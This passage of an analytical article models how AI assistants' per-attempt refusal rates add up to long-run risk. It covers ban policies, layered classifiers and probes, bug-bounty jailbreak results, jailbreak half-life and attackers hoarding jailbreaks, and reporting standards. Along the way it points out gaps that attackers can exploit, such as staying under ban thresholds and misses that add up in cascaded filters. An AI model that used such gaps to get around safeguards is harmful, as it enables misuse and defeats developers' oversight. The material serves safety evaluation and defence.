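An attacker can also write prompts unlike any in the calibration set. The method allows each answer to affect the next attempt, so a developer could calibrate it on complete runs of an automated attacker that rewrites its message after every refusal. The bound would then apply to that attacker on requests of the same kind, and the developer would have to recalibrate when someone improved the attack.

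## From per-attempt refusal rates to long-run safety

If an assistant refuses 99.9% of attempts at a harmful request, each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. The chance of at least one success in a year depends on how often someone tries. If the chance per attempt stays constant, someone who tries once a week has about a 5% chance of obtaining the harmful help within a year, while someone who tries ten times a day has a 97% chance.

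### Ten thousand attackers

Expected failures add up across users. Suppose 10,000 attackers make 100 attempts each in a year, and the refusal rate is 99.999%, so the chance p that any one attempt succeeds is 0.001%. Each attacker has only about a 0.1% chance of success, but their million attempts produce an expected ten failures. If the attempts are independent, the chance of a year without any failure is exp(−10), or about one in 22,000.

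As with unequal messages and universal jailbreaks, an average can hide how concentrated the successes are. An average of ten successes could come from a single attacker, or from many quiet years and one disastrous one. To find risks concentrated in a few messages, Jones and colleagues also forecast the behaviour frequency, which is the share of messages whose p exceeds a chosen threshold.

A developer can also start from a target. If S is the desired probability of no failure in a year with N attempts, solving (1 − p)^N = S gives

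p = 1 − S^(1/N) ≈ −ln(S) / N.

| Harmful attempts per year | p for a 50% chance of no failure | p for a 90% chance | p for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 9,500 | 1 in 99,500 |
| 1 million | 1 in 1.4 million | 1 in 9.5 million | 1 in 99.5 million |
| 1 billion | 1 in 1.4 billion | 1 in 9.5 billion | 1 in 99.5 billion |

A refusal rate of 99.9% misses every target in the table, even against a single attacker who makes about three attempts a day. The lower rows also require failure rates far too low for an affordable test to confirm, even if the test records no failures. Developers who want a year without a safeguard failure therefore have to limit the number of attempts as well as p.

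### Bans, new accounts and attackers who give up

Suppose the service bans an account with probability b after each refusal. The attacker succeeds on the first attempt with probability p. With probability (1 − p)(1 − b), the assistant refuses, the account survives, and the attacker faces the same odds again. The probability P of success before a ban therefore satisfies P = p + (1 − p)(1 − b)P, which gives

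P = p / (p + b − pb).

With p = 0.1% and b = 1%, P is about 9%, and the account lasts 91 attempts on average. Statisticians call the ban a competing event because it ends the attempts before the safeguard has failed. An analyst who treats banned accounts as censored estimates how long the safeguard would last if nobody were banned, not how many attackers succeed.

A banned attacker can open another account. Each account gives a 9% chance of success, so ten give a 61% chance, and the attacker needs 11 on average. Bans don't change the mean of 1,000 attempts per success, but they force the attacker to open about ten replacement accounts. That might take a few minutes, or it could be a serious obstacle if the service checks identity documents. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that retries erode such defences unless the service can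 link the attempts or make them costly.

Attackers may also lose interest. If they quit with probability g after each refusal that doesn't lead to a ban, (1 − b) in the calculation becomes (1 − b)(1 − g). With g = 2%, the chance of success per account falls from 9% to about 3%. But an average quitting rate is a poor guide when some attackers never quit. Suppose there are no bans, 9,900 of 10,000 attackers quit with probability 10% after each refusal, and the other 100 never quit. About 98 of the 9,900 succeed before quitting, and all of the other 100 eventually succeed, so 1% of the attackers account for about half of the successes.

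Stricter bans also affect ordinary users. Suppose each of a million users sends 5,000 harmless messages a year, the assistant wrongly refuses 0.05% of them, and every refusal carries the same risk of a ban.

| Ban probability b per refusal | Attacker's chance per account | Accounts the attacker needs on average | Ordinary users banned per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 2 | 2,500 |
| 1% | 9% | 11 | 25,000 |
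| 10% | 1% | 101 | 221,000 |

Banning accounts for a pattern of refusals works better. If the service bans only after three refusals in one day, and wrongful refusals are independent, it bans about 17 ordinary users a year. An attacker who ignores the rule gets three attempts per account and needs over 300 accounts. An attacker who knows the rule stops after two refusals a day, never loses the account, and has a 52% chance of success within a year. In practice, wrongful refusals aren't independent, since a toxicology student could easily get three in an afternoon.

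Published figures aren't enough to estimate b. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) lists 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024, and its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million for the second half of 2025. A July update from Anthropic gives 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. But Anthropic also bans accounts for being opened from unsupported countries or for breaking its terms of service, according to its *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*. The totals don't show how many bans followed harmful requests, or how many refusals came before each ban.

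Appeals are no better as a measure of false bans. No AI Lockout's *Public Data. Public Sources*, a page that collects such disclosures, lists 52,000 appeals to Anthropic in the second half of 2025, of which 1,700 succeeded. The successful appeals amount to 3.3% of appeals and 0.12% of bans, but only about one ban in 28 was appealed, and nobody knows how many of the others were mistakes.

### Layers that fail together

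Many services use several safeguards at once. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) guarded a model with one filter that reads the user's message and another that reads the answer as the model writes it. They compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where an attack gets through only if the holes line up.

As in the earlier case of a model and a filter, the failure probabilities p₁ and p₂ multiply only if the layers fail independently. If the correlation between their failures is ρ, the chance that both fail is

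p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

If each layer misses 1% of attacks, a correlation of only 0.1 raises the share that both miss from 0.01% to 0.11%.

Sharma and colleagues' automated test allows a rough estimate of how much the filters add to the model's own refusals. On attacks the filters had not been trained on, the model alone refused 14% and the model with filters refused over 95%. About 86% of the attacks therefore got past the model alone and fewer than 5% got past the model with filters, so the filters missed at most about 6% of the attacks that the model failed to refuse. This estimate applies only to that set of attacks, and an attacker who studies the filters would look for attacks they miss.

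Layers can also fail together through the software that connects them. In an earlier test of a prototype, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the result came from a bug that let the service send up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged the answer.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for safeguards that make different mistakes. They trained a probe, a classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations and needs very little compute, and compared it with filters built from separate language models. On about 7,000 conversations from human testers, the probe's scores correlated less with a filter's scores than two filters' scores correlated with each other. Combining the probe with a filter also stopped more attacks and used less compute than combining the two filters.

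In the production version, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the filter, and a weighted sum of the two scores then determines the outcome. This saves a lot of computing, but an attack the probe misses never reaches the filter, so the misses at the two stages add. If the probe misses 2% of attacks and the second stage misses 1% of the rest, the total is about 3%, not the 0.02% that multiplication would give. The developer can reduce the probe's misses by having it send more traffic to the filter.

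### How much effort the layers withstood

Both papers also report tests that offered people money to break the system. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to try to get a prototype to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for up to $15,000. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), and none of them obtained all ten answers at even half the detail of an unguarded model. The prototype refused far more harmless messages than later versions did, one of which added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on ordinary traffic.

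Cunningham and colleagues used eight questions and counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning methods that answered more than five of them at half the unguarded detail or better. (The intervals below follow from the published counts.)

| System | Vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per million attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for messages and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
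| One filter that reads both together | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1 to 32 |
| Two filters in stages | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 3 to 21 |
| Probe, then filter (production version) | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

The rates fall from top to bottom, but the evidence for the last system is weak. Even if it were no better than the first, it would have about a 15% chance of showing so few of the 14 vulnerabilities in its share of the attempts. The guarded models and the rewards also changed between tests. The jailbreaks that got answers to all eight questions are better evidence. Testers found four against the first system, after 27 hours on average, and none against the production version. They found none against the two-stage system either, but experts outside the bounty programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

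The production version refused 0.05% of queries in a trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic in December 2025, so this robustness didn't come from refusing queries indiscriminately.

The rate of one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts can't be used as p for a single request, because a vulnerability is a method that testers develop over many attempts. Discoveries per hour are a more useful measure. The testers spent about 1,736 hours in total, and the person who found the vulnerability needed 30. If 100 equally skilled attackers spent 30 hours each and made discoveries at the testers' overall rate, the chance that at least one would find such a method would be 82%. Because this estimate is based on a single discovery, its 95% interval runs from 4% to nearly 100%.

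### From attackers' effort to expected harm

Thirty hours would put off most people who want a phishing email, but perhaps not someone who has already planned months of work. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) models this comparison between the time needed and the effort an attacker is willing to make. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. This one concerns a hypothetical developer and novices with less than $30,000 who spend at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The paper calls each such effort an "attempt", but "project" is clearer here.

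The expected damage per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of projects per year, D the average damage if one succeeds, p(t) the chance that a project succeeds after t days of work, and f(t) the distribution of how long people are willing to work. Safeguards stretch the time axis. A user who makes Q requests a day needs r/Q days for r requests on an unguarded assistant, and r/Q + E(r) days on a guarded one, where E(r) is the time spent evading safeguards. The chance of success that once came after r/Q days now comes after r/Q + E(r).

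Suppose, as an invented example, that twenty people start a project each year. Each project takes 60 requests, or 30 days at two requests a day, and then has a 10% chance of success. One project succeeds per year on average if half of the people will work for 30 days. If safeguards add 20 days and only a fifth of the people will work for 50 days, the average falls to 0.4. If 0.1 projects a year would have succeeded without any AI, the assistant's contribution falls from 0.9 to 0.3.

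In the model, a single delay may also achieve little. An expert needed a little over seven hours to find a universal jailbreak in one UK test. If E(r) consisted only of that time, it would lengthen a 30-day project by about a day, and hardly anyone would give up. But the developer that Clymer and colleagues describe also patches known jailbreaks every 24 hours. An attacker who needed a new jailbreak each day would spend 30 times seven hours, or 210 hours, on evasion. This is the best case for the developer, because it can only patch jailbreaks that someone notices.

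To estimate E(r), the developer pays skilled testers and records how many harmful requests each one fulfils over time. The testers keep their accounts, but each ban they would have received adds to their recorded time the hours a separate team needed to get a new account past the identity checks. The testers may look for jailbreaks on the internet and buy them on black markets, as a real attacker could. Testing continues after release, and if the predicted risk approaches the limit, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

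Clymer and colleagues check whether that month is short enough by simulating a sudden universal jailbreak that removes all protection. In their example, the risk crosses the limit three months later, because novices still need time to finish their projects. They acknowledge that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days.

The simulation assumes that a public jailbreak doesn't change how many people start projects. That seems optimistic, since news of a working method could attract people who would not otherwise try. Most of the other inputs are expert judgements, and Clymer and colleagues call the simulation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Its main use is to show which quantities a developer would have to defend. A refusal rate affects only E(r). The number of projects, people's patience and the damage matter just as much.

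### Patches, new models and the half-life of a jailbreak

Since every patch or new model restarts the count of attempts, a yearly target has to cover every version. If a service has six versions in a year, and each has a 98% chance of lasting its time in use without a failure, the chance of a year without a failure is 0.98^6, or 89%. To raise that to 99%, each version would need a chance of about 99.8%.

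Once attackers have a universal jailbreak, the important question is how long it keeps working. Suppose they need M days on average to find one, the developer needs R days to notice and patch it, and the search then begins again. The share of time during which a jailbreak works is

R / (M + R).

With M = 30 and R = 5, the service is exposed 14% of the time. Halving the patching time, R, lowers this to 7.7%, as does doubling M, the time attackers need to find a jailbreak. Developers who can't make jailbreaks much harder to find can therefore get the same reduction by patching them faster.

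An attacker who keeps a jailbreak secret also delays the patch. The essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* models the choice between using a jailbreak now and saving it for a more capable model. The chance that it still works after Δ months is 2^(−Δ/h), where h is its half-life. Its value, if it works, grows in a straight line as 1 + Δ/τ, where τ is the time in which the models' capabilities double. The attacker maximizes

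U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ).

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best delay, Δ = h/ln 2 − τ, or no delay if that is negative. The essay uses 4.3 months for τ, based on estimates by METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete. With that value, waiting increases the jailbreak's expected value if the half-life exceeds about three months. If the half-life is a year, the best delay is 13 months. The jailbreak then has a 47% chance of still working, but is worth four times as much if it does, so waiting nearly doubles its expected value.

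If attackers reason this way, the jailbreaks in circulation today are weaker than the best ones that exist, and a quiet year is less reassuring than it looks. But the result depends heavily on h, and the essay offers no measurements of it. For comparison, it cites an estimate that secret software flaws survive a median of about five years. Putting a five-year half-life into the formula gives a delay of almost seven years, which few criminals would accept. The formula also leaves out impatience and spreads the risk of losing a jailbreak evenly over time, though much of that risk probably comes on the days developers release new models.

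### From the first failure to harm

A first failure may do no harm. Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert who wants to make a weapon needs detailed help with most of the steps, and that the help must be reliable because a non-expert can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one. They therefore tested for universal jailbreaks rather than single harmful answers.

Evading a filter can also make the answers worse. Claude Opus 4 got 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions right when Cunningham and colleagues asked them in plain form. When they disguised the questions with two attacks on the older filters, the score dropped to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. If a project needed five such answers and the attacker could check none of them, the chance that all five were right would fall from 22% to 0.4% or 2.8%. These were multiple-choice questions, so the figures only illustrate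 how errors accumulate. The difference between the two attacks is a reason for caution, since a better disguise might reduce accuracy only slightly.

Answers also differ in how much they help an attacker. Clymer and colleagues grade each one from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as an unguarded model would give. A 1% chance of an answer graded 0.1 has the same expected value per attempt as a 0.1% chance of an answer graded 1. But if the attacker needs the full details, only the second is dangerous.

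Someone who can't check answers cares how often an attack works, rather than whether it ever does. If a request has success probability p, k independent attempts all succeed with probability p^k, and the expected share of requests in a set on which all k succeed is the average of p^k. Suppose p is 90% for half of the requests and 10% for the other half. Ten attempts succeed at least once on 83% of the requests, but succeed every time on only 17%. The 83% is ASR@10, which suits someone who can recognise a good answer, for example by running a program. The 17% is closer to the position of someone who has to trust whatever comes back.

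In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) propose a measure of this kind, which counts an attack message as successful only if a judge returns k harmful verdicts in a row. They tested four attacks on five open models, with two automatic judges. Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in every combination.

When Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature to 0, so that it always gave the same verdict on the same answer, the success rate was the same with ten verdicts as with one. They conclude that the judge's randomness caused the whole drop of 12 to 24 points. The drop therefore reflects how often the judge's verdicts on the same answer varied, not how often an attacker's message stopped working.

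In another part of their study, they searched for attack messages and kept only those that drew harmful answers from the model ten times out of ten, instead of requiring just one harmful answer. These messages did 12 to 30 points better in the later ten-verdict test. An attacker who wants a dependable method could select messages the same way, but the search would take longer.

The size of these effects is uncertain. The paper mentions a set of ten prompts in one place and 1,000 in another. With ten prompts repeated five times each, a success rate of 80% would have a 95% interval of 67% to 89% at best. The models also had fairly weak safeguards, and Monteuuis and colleagues leave open whether commercial assistants behave the same way.

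### Proposals for reporting, and their costs

Few published results include the data these calculations need. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, reviewed 373 studies of AI testing and safety and then looked for public data on ten models. They found a single-attempt success rate for seven of the models, but a 100-attempt rate for only two, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. For the other eight, they used indirect estimates of the 100-attempt rate, which is hard to reconcile with their own warning against guessing multi-attempt results from single attempts.

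They want testers to choose several attempt limits before the test and publish the result at each one. Testers who choose a single limit afterwards could pick the one that makes the model or the attack look best. The report should also explain when testing stops, how the judge treats partial answers, what the attacker can see, and whether the attempts are near-copies, independent variations or adaptive. It should name the exact version of the model, with its settings and tools, and give the share of harmless requests that the system refuses. Monteuuis and colleagues would add the judge's temperature and the number of consecutive successes the test requires.

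Ulurmak and Kurban suggest keeping three separate records of information that a single safety score would hide. The first covers the attacks and their results. The second covers the model version and the origin of every figure, including which ones are estimates. The third covers who ran the test, what access they had, and whether they had a conflict of interest.

A tester who makes 100 attempts per request already has the results for 1 and 10 attempts in the log, so those results add almost no cost. The expense comes from testing at the largest limit and repeating the test for every version. At the earlier estimate of $27,000 for 10,000 attempts at each of 159 requests, testing six versions a year would cost about $160,000, excluding pay for people to check the failures.

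Testing also has drawbacks that are harder to express in money. If testers publish their attacks, others can check the work, but developers can train against those attacks and the test loses its value. If they keep the attacks private, outsiders have to trust the result. Regularly replacing the attacks makes it difficult to compare this year's model with last year's, so Ulurmak and Kurban suggest combining a fixed set with fresh, hidden ones. Outside testers often can't tell which version of a commercial model they are using, because the developer can change the model or its filters without changing the name. Ulurmak and Kurban advise making a narrower claim in that case.

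Their list covers tests of a model and its filters. To predict what happens on a public service, a reader would also need to know how often accounts are banned after refusals, what share of new accounts the service can link to banned ones, and how long it takes to patch a jailbreak. Developers have good reason not to publish all of these figures, since an attacker who reads that the limit is three refusals a day will stop at two. They could still show the figures to an outside auditor, who would publish only the resulting risk estimate.
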